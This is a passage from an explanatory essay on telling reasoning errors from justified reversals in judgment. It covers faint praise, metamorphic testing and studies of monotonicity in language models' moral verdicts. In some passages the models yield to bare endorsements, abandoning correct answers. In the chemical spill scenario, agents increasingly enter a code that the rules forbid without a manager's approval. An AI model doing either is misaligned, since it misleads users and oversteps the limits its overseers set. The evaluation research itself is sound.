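The effect of faint praise also depends on what it is compared with. If the referee had replied with no praise at all, James would be neither excellent nor punctual, and the chance that he is good would be 0.02/(0.02 + 0.32), or about 6%. Faint praise therefore makes James look worse than if the referee had not been asked, but better than if the reply had contained no praise. Similarly, a tester can expect a lower judgment when someone offers a weak argument than when the story has no speaker, though the argument may raise the judgment if the comparison story has the same speaker staying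 silent.

In *When Good Evidence Goes Bad* (2011), Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman reported that people who had read weak evidence that something would happen thought it less likely than people who had read no evidence. They called this the weak evidence effect and regarded it as an error: people concentrate on the weak cause in front of them and forget that other causes could produce the same result. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) argues that even a perfectly rational observer can show this effect. In its model, researchers attempt a random number of weak and strong experiments and report them selectively. If a stronger experiment would have been easy to do, a report of only weak evidence may suggest that the stronger ones failed.

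Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested whether people's expectations about the speaker matter. In their game, the player judges whether five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more than 5 inches. A contestant who wants the player to say "longer" shows one stick. Suppose it is 6 inches long and every length is equally likely. If the contestant picked it at random, the other four should average 5 inches, so the expected average for all five is (6 + 4 × 5)/5 = 5.2. If the contestant picked the longest, the other four lie between 1 and 6 inches and should average 3.5. The expected average is then (6 + 4 × 3.5)/5 = 4, so the player should say "shorter".

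Only players who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence turned against them after seeing a weakly favourable stick. A general failure to combine evidence would not easily explain this, since players with and without that expectation saw the same kind of stick. The result also gives little support to the idea that the weak evidence effect is always a mistake.

The inference works the same way with moral arguments. Suppose Helen's friend, who badly wants her to keep her promise to meet him, tells her only that the café has good cakes. If he would have mentioned any urgent need to see her, she can reasonably conclude that he has none. She now has less reason to go than she had supposed, even though the cakes are a small reason in favour.

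### Telling the explanations apart

Averaging explains the judgments of the penalties better than an inference from the speaker's choice does. The road sign states the whole penalty, and, as Weaver and colleagues point out, adding a little community service does not make a $750 fine any smaller.

Their experiment on hotels is less clear. People would pay $108.80 a night for a hotel that advertised a five-star pool, but $92.45 if it also advertised a three-star restaurant. Customers might infer that the second hotel had nothing better than the restaurant to add, but they should then think even less of the first hotel, which added nothing at all. The inference explains the lower price only if customers expect hotels to list a few amenities whatever their quality, so that a mediocre restaurant is worse than they would otherwise have assumed.

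Averaging does not explain every case in which faint praise lowers a judgment. Suppose a reader's confidence in James starts at 50 out of 100, and his punctuality alone would justify 60. Any average of the two is above 50, so averaging predicts that the letter praising his punctuality will help him. Averaging can explain a fall only when the added point alone would justify a lower judgment than the one people already hold.

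In some stories, more victims may lead to milder punishment because many people are hard to picture. In others, the cause may be a change of standard. Readers told about thirty victims might also assume that each lost less, unless the story states the losses, as it did for the negligent adviser's clients. Neither averaging nor faint praise explains the effect.

Three changes to an experiment would help to separate averaging from inference.

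| Change | If people average | If people infer from the speaker's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw selects the added point | The judgment still falls | The judgment no longer falls |
| The same person judges both versions side by side | The fall usually disappears | The fall remains |
| The point is better than the current judgment but worse than people expected from the speaker | The judgment rises | The judgment may fall |

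The second row holds because people can draw an inference while keeping the alternative in mind. If two candidates are equally promising, but one has no letter and the other has a letter that praises only punctuality, a careful reader can look at both files and still prefer the candidate with no letter.

Barnett and colleagues came close to the comparison in the first row, but they compared players who already had different expectations and who may have differed in other ways. Assigning the source at random would avoid this problem. A tester could tell some readers that Helen's friend chose the point about the cakes, and tell others that a stranger drew it from a hat containing every reason to go. If both groups became less favourable to her going, the friend's choice could not explain the change in both. A tester who is not interested in the inference can tell every reader that the point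 came from the hat.

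## How to tell an error from a justified reversal

Suppose 62 of 100 readers say that Helen should stop for an injured cyclist, but only 55 of another 100 say so when a second cyclist lies hurt beside him. The second group may have averaged the two injuries. They may instead have suspected a trap, which would justify the lower figure. The difference may also be due to chance.

### Testing without an answer key

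Software engineers face a similar difficulty with programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that computes the sine of 12 as −0.5365. Few people can tell whether that is right. But sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), so a tester can run the program again on π − 12 and compare the two outputs. If they differ, at least one is wrong. This method, called metamorphic testing, dates from a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen and others.

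The expected relation can also be an inequality. A search for "metamorphic testing" should return no more results than a search for "metamorphic". When Segura and colleagues tried this on Google, they got 8,380 and about 4.2 million results, respectively. Some relations hold only under certain conditions. For example, the shortest route from A to B is as long as the shortest route from B to A only if no street is one-way.

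Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the idea to programs that process language, in a method called CheckList. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city's name with another's. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in only one direction, if at all. In one directional test, they added phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets about airlines. A program that rates how positive a text is failed if its rating rose by more than 0.1. Google's program failed in 34.6% of cases and Microsoft's in 0.8%.

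Testers have since applied such relations to large language models. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on three models, which violated the expected relation 18% of the time. When the researchers checked 967 violations by hand, they judged only 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty edit to the input. For example, one edit intended as a harmless spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. In *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a member of the same group adds that false alarms are hard to avoid because language is ambiguous.

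Moral stories leave even more room for false alarms, because a perfectly clear sentence can still change what the other facts contribute.

### Preparing the story

Each step in the table prevents one kind of false alarm.

| Step | False alarm it prevents |
|---|---|
| Fix the verdict scale | The two versions measure different things, such as permissibility and praise |
| Settle the expected direction beforehand, without asking for verdicts | The tester counts a moral disagreement as an error |
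| State the enabling conditions in both versions | The added fact switches off or weakens another reason |
| Remove overlap | The added fact repeats something already in the story |
| Stipulate the facts | Readers draw conclusions from somebody's choice to mention the fact |
| Use an irrelevant sentence as a control | Any extra sentence would have moved the verdict |

Fixing the scale means keeping the whole question the same, including the order of its parts. In one experiment in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), four language models changed 22.8% of their verdicts on everyday disputes when they had to explain the verdict before giving it rather than after.

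To settle which way the second cyclist's injury counts, the tester can ask a separate group whether it counts for stopping, against stopping or neither. The tester should not also ask them what Helen ought to do, since people who have just given a verdict may pick the direction that fits it. If the group disagrees, the tester can drop the consideration or ask each judge which way it counts, on a different occasion from the verdict. With the second method, a utilitarian who says that a sadist's pleasure counts in favour of an act passes if more pleasure makes the verdict more favourable.

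The enabling conditions for Helen's story are that she promised freely, that she can help everyone who is hurt, and that nobody else is coming. Stating them helps, but it does not fully control what readers assume. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Those who read about a democracy also tended to think the country was richer, more Christian and more likely to be an American ally. Specifying the country's alliances, trade and military strength brought the two groups' beliefs on these points closer together, but the groups still differed on wealth and religion. Continuing to add details would not solve this, because the story would eventually become implausible.

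Overlap is easier to check. The tester can show people the original story and ask whether the new fact is already true in it. If a group of cyclists has crashed in the story, most readers will assume that several are hurt. Adding "a second cyclist is hurt" then gives Helen no new reason to stop, and it may lower approval if readers conclude that *only* two are hurt. When considerations work through a shared effect, as heat and rain do through discomfort, it is safer to change that effect directly.

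Telling readers to take the story at face value may not be enough to make them accept a stipulation. Dafoe and colleagues told some readers that the situation was general and not about any real country, and these readers drew the same conclusions as the rest. A story in which chance decided the outcome worked much better. In it, a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president died and the army took over, and in the other both the president and the democracy survived. Readers could infer little else about the country from where the bullet went. Similarly, Helen could see a branch fall as two cyclists pass. In one version it injures both, and in the second it injures one and misses the other, who rides on without noticing.

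Choosing a fact by lottery does not always stop readers from inferring other things from it. In another experiment, researchers told readers that their employer allocated childcare places by lottery, and that they had won or lost. Winners and losers still formed different ideas of the employer, perhaps because winners assumed that there were many places and losers that there were few. A tester who draws facts from a hat should therefore give every reader the same description of what is in it. The tester can also ask about things that the added fact should not affect, such as how badly the first cyclist is hurt. If the answers differ between versions, the story has changed in more than one way.

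The irrelevant sentence serves as a control, showing how much the verdict moves when the text changes in a way that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and a language model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Rewording a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first figure is weak evidence of sensitivity to gender. Longer edits also changed more answers, so the irrelevant sentence should be about as long as the sentence under test.

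The neutral text should match in tone too. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found that pleasant and unpleasant passages could shift moral verdicts even when they had nothing to do with the case. The study excluded events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their usual duties. As a further check on neutrality, *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) added text to statistics questions with known answers and found that, on average across 26 models, the text neither helped nor hurt performance. A tester could do the same with moral questions whose answers are obvious.

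### How large a fall has to be

If the tester repeated the experiment with new readers, the two rates would come out slightly different. The standard error measures how much their difference typically varies by chance. For two independent groups with approval rates p₁ and p₂ and n answers each, it is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

With rates of 0.62 and 0.55 and 100 answers each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.002356 + 0.002475) = 0.070, or 7.0 percentage points, so the fall of 7 points is about one standard error. Even if the second cyclist made no difference to anyone, a fall at least this large would occur about one time in six, so the result doesn't show that the second cyclist had an effect. With 1,000 answers each, the standard error is 2.2 points and the same fall is about 3.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a fall that large less than once in a thousand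 experiments.

A fall in approval that is too large to be chance may still have nothing to do with the second cyclist. Suppose another 1,000 readers instead see a sentence about the colour of the cyclist's jacket, and 57% of them approve of stopping. That sentence has lowered approval by 5 points, and the one about the second cyclist lowered it by only 2 more, which is within one standard error. Extra text makes these readers less likely to approve, but the experiment provides no evidence that they count a second injury against stopping.

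The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. We can learn a lot about one story from a thousand answers about it, but little about other stories, and a program's answers to ten rewordings of the same story are not ten independent pieces of evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats each question and all its rewordings as a single unit. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If that were true here, the fall of 3.2 standard errors would be a fall of between 1.3 and 1.9 standard errors.

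With several stories, the tester should compare the two versions of each story before averaging, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for language models. Suppose approval falls from 90% to 84% in one story, from 60% to 52% in another and from 30% to 23% in a third. The average falls from 60% to 53%, which looks small compared with the differences between stories, but approval fell by 6 to 8 points in every story. Using more stories also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each of 20 stories, the chance of at least one is 64%, so each story needs a stricter threshold.

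When a tester strengthens a consideration through several levels, some dips in approval are almost inevitable. Libert and colleagues allow for this by comparing the verdict's total movement with its net movement. If approval goes from 40% to 48%, 45%, 60% and 70%, the total movement is 8 + 3 + 15 + 10 = 36 points and the net movement is 30, an excess of 6 points. With 500 answers at each level, as in their experiment, their formula allows an excess of up to about 7.5 points for chance, so this series passes. The allowance is lenient because it is calculated as if the true rate never changed, and chance produces fewer reversals when the true rate is climbing.

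### Crossing the consideration with the suspected defeater

If approval still falls after these precautions, someone might defend the readers by saying that two injured cyclists look like a staged accident. The tester can check this by writing four versions of the story. Helen finds either one cyclist or two, and in every version she has heard of two thieves who always work together, posing as injured cyclists on this road and robbing anyone who stops. In half of the versions the thieves are still at large, and in the other half the police arrested them last month. All four versions mention the thieves, so the mention alone cannot explain any difference between them. A lone cyclist should arouse little suspicion, because the thieves always work as a pair.

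If the suspicion of thieves explains the reversal, approval should fall only in the versions where thieves are at large. The table gives invented approval rates for two groups of readers, with 1,000 answers to each version.

| Readers | Thieves | One cyclist | Two cyclists | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Arrested | 63% | 71% | +8 |
| Group A | At large | 60% | 35% | −25 |
| Group B | Arrested | 63% | 54% | −9 |
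| Group B | At large | 60% | 50% | −10 |

Group A's answers support the defence. The second cyclist raises approval when the road is safe and lowers it when the road is unsafe, and the two changes differ by 33 points (standard error 3.0). Group B's approval falls by 9 points, about four standard errors, even when the thieves are in custody, and by only 1 point more when they are at large, so the thieves do not explain the reversal.

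Group A's rates also predict how many readers must have suspected a trap in the original story, which did not mention thieves. If a share s of them did, and they reacted like the readers who knew that the thieves were at large, approval should change by

8(1 − s) − 25s points.

This equals −7 when s is about 45%. The tester can ask readers whether they suspected a trap. If only 5% did, approval should have risen by about 6 points, and the original fall remains unexplained.

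Some defeaters should produce a different pattern because the added words themselves suggest them. For example, "made her swear" may suggest that the friend threatened Helen. If both versions already say that the friend threatened her, approval of going is low from the start, and the added words can't lower it much further. If both versions say that nobody pressured her, the words no longer suggest a threat. The reversal should disappear in both cases. Because the expected pattern depends on the defeater, the tester has to write it down before collecting the answers.

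### Defeaters invented afterwards

A judge may propose a defeater after seeing a surprising result, since people often notice one only then. But the result that prompted the proposal cannot also confirm it, so the tester needs new answers from a crossed design. This requirement addresses the objection that a judge can excuse any failure by inventing a defeater afterwards. Repeated attempts need a stricter standard. If a judge proposes ten baseless defeaters and each has a one-in-twenty chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The tester can guard against this by using new stories to retest any defeater that passes.

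An erroneous reversal can still pass this test if it depends consistently on a morally irrelevant factor. Suppose a judge reliably turns against stopping for two cyclists if they are wearing green. Crossing the number of cyclists with the colour of their clothes would produce the same pattern as group A's. This would show that the verdict depends on the colour, but not that it should. So the people who settled the expected direction must also say, again without seeing the verdicts, whether the proposed defeater could matter. If they disagree, the reversal stays unclassified. But they will agree more often about whether green clothes matter than about whether Helen should break her promise.

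### Judges who never change their answer

A judge who always says "stop" passes every test of weak monotonicity. A judge who tosses a coin also passes, apart from chance variation, because half of the answers are "stop" whatever the story. Libert and colleagues detect the coin-tosser with a separate measure of decisiveness. If a judge chooses an option with probability p, the measure is 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 0.64 when p is 0.9. The judge who always says "stop" scores the maximum of 1, so this measure does not detect that judge.

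To catch a judge who always gives the same answer, the tester needs cases in which the answer has to change. Libert and colleagues write two further versions of each dilemma, in which everyone affected and everyone in authority agrees, once in favour of acting and once against. In Helen's story, the cyclist could be bleeding to death in one version and be unhurt and waving her on in the other. This judge gets half of these cases right. The score for this part is 2c − 1, where c is the share of correct answers, so the judge scores 0. The overall score is a geometric mean of the parts, so it is 0 too.

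Being rigid still has some advantages even with these extra cases. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that the easiest way to do well on the other measures may be to hold a firm preference and make exceptions only when everyone agrees. They therefore advise against using the score as a reward in training.

### What a pass and a failure establish

A pass rules out only reversals large enough for the test to detect. If approval is 62% in both versions, 1,000 answers per version make it unlikely that the true rate fell by more than about 4 points. With only 100 answers per version, it could have fallen by as much as about 11 points. The tester should decide beforehand how large a fall would matter and collect enough answers to rule out a fall of that size.

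Passing the test also doesn't show that the verdicts are right. Chen, Kuo and colleagues define the relations in such tests as necessary properties of a correct program in *Metamorphic testing*, but an incorrect program may have them too. In about 27% of the tests that Cho and colleagues ran, the expected relation held even though the model's original answer was wrong. A moral judge might likewise give every stranger's injury a hundredth of its proper weight. The judge's approval of stopping to help would rise with each additional cyclist, as it should, but the judge would still favor Helen walking past two dying people to be on time for coffee.

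A failure that survives the control sentence, the noise calculation and every plausible defeater shows that the two verdicts are inconsistent, given the agreed direction of the added reason. If different people judged the two versions, the inconsistency is in the group's verdicts, and perhaps not in any one member's. As with the sine of 12, at least one of the results must be wrong, but the test does not show which. Approval of 62% may have been too high in the one-cyclist version, or 55% too low in the two-cyclist version, and only an argument about what Helen owes the cyclists and her friend can settle that.

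## What the checks have found in AI systems

Researchers found violations of monotonicity in simple scoring programs before they looked for them in language models. Designers can rule out these violations in advance when a program scores people from a few numbers, but this is much harder when a program reads stories.

### Higher grades, lower scores

In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) trained several programs on the records of US law students to predict who would pass the bar exam. The programs used only a student's undergraduate grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school admission test. A school might use such predictions to award places or scholarships.

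One of the programs, a neural network, sometimes gave lower scores to students with better results. When two students both had an LSAT score of 15, it rated one with a grade average of 2.7 above one with 3.5. When both had a grade average of 2.5, it rated one with an LSAT score of 10 above one with 15. The network was trained on data from 19,064 students, but few had results in this range, so a handful of unusual cases could have shaped its predictions there.

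Wang and Gupta removed the fault by training a different kind of program under a constraint. Its score is a sum of two curves,

score = c₁(grades) + c₂(LSAT),

and during training neither curve may ever slope downwards. Raising one result while the other stays fixed therefore can't lower the total. This is the additive model of reasons with weak monotonicity built in. The constrained program was right about 94.97% of the students it had not seen before, compared with 94.89% for the neural network. Without the constraint, the two-curve program also scored 94.89%, and it too penalised some students for better grades.

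The constraint may have reduced accuracy more in another test, on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. An unconstrained program rated people who were five or six months behind on their bills as less likely to default than people who were two or three months behind. When the program used all 24 available facts about each customer, preventing this reduced its accuracy from 82.02% to 80.86%. This drop of 1.2 points may well be real, although Wang and Gupta attribute it to chance. They tested the programs on about 6,000 customers, so the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.7 points.

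Whether the neural network made an error depends on what its score is for. If the score is a forecast of bar exam results, it could be correct to rank a lower grade average above a higher one. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a 2.7. An average of 2.7 would then suggest that someone had studied there, and its students might do better in the bar exam than people with a 3.5 from elsewhere. If the score is a judgment of who deserves a scholarship, the same ranking penalises people for doing well. A school that used the forecast to decide who deserved a scholarship would be confusing two verdict scales.

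A constraint also builds in the designers' view of whether a feature should raise or lower a score. In a third test, on requests for donations to schools, Wang and Gupta required that a school's poverty never lower its score. The program ranked the requests as accurately as before, but the decision to favour poorer schools came from the researchers, not the data.

The method works only for inputs that have an order, as Wang and Gupta acknowledge, so it does not apply directly to photographs or addresses. It also does not apply directly to a story about Helen's promise, since no single number in the text represents how binding the promise is. Researchers have mostly had to look for reversals in language models after training.

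### Bail for a worse record

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, whether 1,560 suspects from ProPublica's data should get bail. For each suspect, they also wrote five versions with a worse criminal record and five with a milder one, by changing the number of earlier offences or the seriousness of the charge.

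For 78 suspects, or 5%, the answer moved the wrong way. Most of these changes were to or from "undecided". Only 10 were outright reversals, 3 in which a worse record changed a refusal to release and 7 in which a milder record changed release to a refusal.

The model also had five chances to be inconsistent about each suspect. If it first refused bail, any of the five worse records could produce a violation, and if it first granted bail, any of the five milder ones could. If the five comparisons were independent and each went wrong 1% of the time, 4.9% of suspects (1 − 0.99⁵) would have at least one violation. The count also depended on the model's settings. At a setting that makes its answers more random, only 21 suspects had violations, and 2 of those were outright reversals.

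The outright reversals are hard to justify, because an extra crime is plainly no reason to release a suspect. Fluri and colleagues chose bail decisions over predictions of reoffending for this reason, since the chance of reoffending might conceivably fall after some number of crimes. It is less clear whether the model was responding to the extra crime at all. Changing an irrelevant detail in the same records would show how often its answers change without a relevant reason.

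The same model did much worse at forecasting quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year. Its forecasts badly violated the expected order on 42% of these questions, compared with 16% for the stronger GPT-4. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the bail decisions were more consistent because each depended on only a few facts.

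### Three dilemmas for AI agents

The most complete test of monotonicity in moral decisions so far uses much richer stories. Libert and colleagues tested nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model played an agent that can use software tools, read a scripted history, and then had to choose whether to take one particular action.

| Scenario | The action | What increases over five levels |
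|---|---|---|
| Chemical spill | Enter a code to stop a leak, as an engineer asks but the rules forbid without a manager's approval | The harm, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school |
| Smart home | Recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it as too expensive | The extra cost, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension |
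| Financial service | Tell a customer directly how the company uses personal data, instead of sending a link to the policy | The sensitivity of the data, from a name and email address to medical records |

The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings at each of the five levels and ran every combination 100 times. The monotonicity score compares the rates at which a model took the action at the five levels, averaged over the wordings. Suppose the rates are 0.10, 0.40, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. The net movement is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.8, and the total movement is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.0. Before any correction for noise, the score is

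0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8.

The correction subtracts the back-and-forth expected by chance, about 0.07 here, from the total, which raises the score to 0.8/0.93, or 0.86. A series scores 1 if its reversals are no larger than chance would produce.

Nine models were tested on three scenarios, and only 5 of the 27 model-scenario pairs scored below 0.9. All nine models scored 1 on the chemical spill. GPT-5.4 showed the clearest reversal in the smart-home scenario. It recommended the upgrade less and less often up to the fourth price, then more often at the fifth. This looks like an error, since a higher price is a reason against the sale, but the model could have taken the highest price as a sign of a much better product. Stating exactly what the upgrade includes in every version could test that explanation.

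Llama 3.3 scored 0.57 in the financial scenario, and its failure is harder to classify. More sensitive data may give the customer a stronger claim to a direct answer, or may make it more important to send the exact legal text. Someone who consistently held either view would disclose steadily more or steadily less as the data became more sensitive. Llama tended to disclose less, but its rate fluctuated and stayed fairly close to 50%, so its answers suggest indecision more than a considered view.

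Some of the low scores may also be due to how the scenarios were worded. The noise correction treats the 500 answers at each level as independent, although they come from only five texts. Rewording a scenario without changing any relevant fact moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate by as much as 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models moved by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. If the wording of one text lowered a model's rate on that text by 50 points at the third level only, the average at that level would drop by 10 points and look like a reversal.

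Averaging can also hide reversals, as these invented rates show.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 20% | 60% | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| Second wording | 20% | 30% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Average | 20% | 45% | 50% | 60% | 80% |

The rate falls once in each wording, but the average across wordings rises at every step and so scores 1. Scoring each wording separately would show the falls, but those scores would be noisier because each level would have 100 answers instead of 500.

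### What a perfect score allows

The score accepts steady movement in either direction, so a model can score perfectly even if it moves the wrong way. In the chemical scenario, though, every model that did not already enter the code nearly every time became more willing to enter it as the harm increased, which is the expected direction.

A model also gets a monotonicity score of 1 if its answers never change. In the smart-home scenario, such a model must be wrong at one end of the price scale, because the upgrade may well help the customer at a trivial price but does harm at half the pension. The price counts against the sale at every level, so the rate of recommending the upgrade should fall steadily as the price rises. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly changed their rates, which can't lower their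 monotonicity scores.

### Choosing the worse option

To test dominance, the researchers added facts that settle each dilemma. In one version of the financial scenario, the customer cites the law that authorises disclosure, which makes disclosure better for everyone. In the other, the company's legal team warns that the internal documents contain errors and the customer would rather read the policy online, so disclosure is worse for everyone.

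Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.43 on these cases. The score is twice the share of correct choices minus one, so the model chose correctly 71.5% of the time. Half of the cases called for disclosure. If the model got all of those right, it got only 43% of the others right. In transcripts, it insisted on giving the customer specific information that the legal team had just called unreliable. Most of these failures must be errors, because even a person who values openness for its own sake has little reason to pass on faulty information to someone who doesn't want it.

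Mistral Large, GLM 5.1 and Llama 3.3 also did badly in the financial scenario, apparently for a different reason. Their answers to the original dilemma were close to random, and they remained erratic after the added facts had settled it. GPT-5.4 was also erratic on the original dilemma but made no mistakes on the settled versions, so a model can have the first problem without the second.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.26 (63% correct) in the smart-home scenario is more open to dispute. In one of the settled versions, a person responsible for the elderly customer asks for the upgrade. A model might still refuse to recommend it because this person could be taking advantage of the customer, especially when the upgrade costs half the pension. In that case the list of respects is incomplete, and the sale does not dominate. Libert and colleagues concede that people could contest their judgments about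 who has legitimate authority.

They conclude from all their results that agents based on language models may not yet be the kind of thing that anyone can meaningfully align with human values. Most of the evidence for this comes from the effects of rewording. The models did relatively well on monotonicity, and three scenarios are too few to show how often reversals occur elsewhere.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested a related kind of consistency by asking five widely used models to choose between violations of different moral principles, at several levels of severity. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, it can't be choosing by a single ranking of how bad the violations are. The models' choices often fitted no such ranking, even allowing for random error. A reason's weight can depend on the alternative, as in Kamm's case of the café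 and the burning building, so circular judgments aren't necessarily mistakes. But anyone defending them would have to explain what each alternative changes. Even without a single ranking, a tester can check whether making one violation worse ever makes a model more willing to choose it over the same alternative.

### New reasons or more emphasis

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 language models 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, along with versions meant to make breaking the rule more attractive. These versions mostly added words, whereas Libert and colleagues strengthened a consideration already in the story.

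In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. One version adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, another adds a recording of the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages your family.

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the three kinds of change raised support for breaking the rule by 8, 11 and 12 points respectively. People responded most strongly to family ties, and most models to stated consequences.

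Some models moved slightly the wrong way in individual dilemmas, but chance could explain many of these movements. Each model answered each version of a dilemma 60 times, so if its true rate of rule-breaking was 20% in both versions, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points. When Sauter and Schirmer grouped the dilemmas by moral rule and averaged over the models, the only fall was 1.3 points, for family ties in dilemmas about cheating. That group contained a single dilemma, so these results don't show a reversal that needs explaining.

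Whether the movements in the expected direction were justified depends on what the new words added. Saving the hostages already implies preventing innocent deaths, so mentioning those deaths repeats a reason, but preventing further crimes is a new one. A reader may learn from the screams that the hostages are suffering now, or the screams may only emphasize what the reader had assumed. Making the hostages your family strengthens the reason to save them if special relationships matter morally, but a utilitarian who counts everyone equally would say it changes nothing.

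The researchers intended to change only what stood out, while keeping the outcomes and the number of people the same. To the extent that they succeeded, a model that weighed the reasons correctly should not have changed its choices. Such a model would pass a test of invariance that the actual models would fail, but both would pass a test of weak monotonicity. The largest changes came in a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform. After the researchers added a mention of sleepless nights and anxiety, some models went from never choosing the ban to always choosing it. Distress is a reason to act, but it is doubtful that this much distress, which a reader might have assumed anyway, should settle the matter.

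Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not include irrelevant sentences as a control. However, text length is unlikely to explain the results. The emotional versions were the longest, averaging 49 words, but the versions about consequences, which averaged 46, had a larger effect. The versions about family were only a word or two longer than the originals and still shifted the verdicts.

They also found a way to adjust these responses in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded how its internal activity differed between the original and altered dilemmas, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered. Subtracting enough of it cancelled the effect of the new words, and subtracting still more caused the new words to make the model less willing to break the rule. An adjustment meant to stop a model from overreacting can thus create reversals, whereas Wang and Gupta's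 constraint makes them impossible. The adjustment also lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability and ethics by 1 to 3 points.

### Irrelevant details and protests of innocence

van Nuenen and Sachdeva provide the missing control, though for different models and stories. Their disputes came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,939 of these posts they removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. Two reviewers checked 100 of the study's altered posts and found the central conflict intact in all of them.

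These small edits changed 7.5% of the four models' verdicts. When the researchers ran each model three times on the same unaltered post, the verdicts differed 8.3% of the time. They conclude that the edits had little effect beyond the models' own inconsistency.

That comparison is too favorable to the models, because each edited post was run only once. If a model departs from its usual verdict in 1 run out of 20, three runs will fail to agree about 14% of the time, but a single new run will differ from the usual verdict only 5% of the time. With three-run disagreement at 8.3%, chance alone should change between 3% and 6% of verdicts. The edits probably did have a small effect, which is clearest for GPT-4.1. Its three runs disagreed on 3.9% of posts, while its verdict changed after 7.3% of the edits.

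Verdict changes caused by irrelevant details are instability errors. They went in both directions about equally, so they don't show that the models gave the details a consistent weight. A tester who adds a real reason to a story should still expect this instability alone to move a few verdicts the wrong way.

Retelling a post from another point of view changed far more verdicts (24.3%). These changes are harder to call errors because the retellings dropped the forum's jargon and the researchers adapted the instructions to each format, so the models may have been answering a slightly different question.

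One reversal in the study was systematic. When the researchers added sentences meant to help the narrator, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here," the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone rose by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and three of the four models had said that nobody was at fault. When one of these sentences replaced his question about whether he was in the wrong, three of the four blamed him.

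This reversal could be justified. Protesting one's innocence is little reason for others to believe it, so the direction the researchers expected was doubtful. The edit also removed a sign that the man was willing to reconsider, which makes him look more controlling. That bears more on his character than on whether he should have questioned her choice, but a verdict of "at fault" could reflect either. Adding the protest without removing his question would show how much of the change came from removing his self-doubt.

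### Endorsement without an argument

People often include someone else's opinion in a moral question without adding an argument. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine language models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. Some questions were factual and others moral. Each had two possible answers, and a published benchmark marked one as correct.

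On moral questions, the strongest endorsements moved models from the wrong answer to the right one 36.8% of the time and from the right answer to the wrong one 37.1%. The ratio of the first rate to the second averaged 1.04 across the models. On factual questions it averaged 1.58, so the models were more selective there about which endorsements to follow. Asking for reasoning before the answer raised both moral rates to about 51%, and telling the models to judge independently lowered both to about 17%.

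None of this violates monotonicity. If an expert's opinion is some evidence for an answer, a model should move towards whichever answer the expert favours, even if it is wrong. The models' starting answers to the moral questions also matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Models at that level have no basis for telling good advice from bad, so we would expect them to follow both at nearly equal rates.

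The models gave way easily even when they seemed sure, which is harder to defend. When a model had assigned the right answer a probability above 90%, misleading endorsements still overturned that answer 41.2% of the time on moral questions and 19.3% of the time on factual ones. Either the original confidence was too high or the models gave the bare endorsement too much weight. The models tested were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The more capable of them resisted misleading endorsements better on factual questions, but capability made no difference on moral ones.
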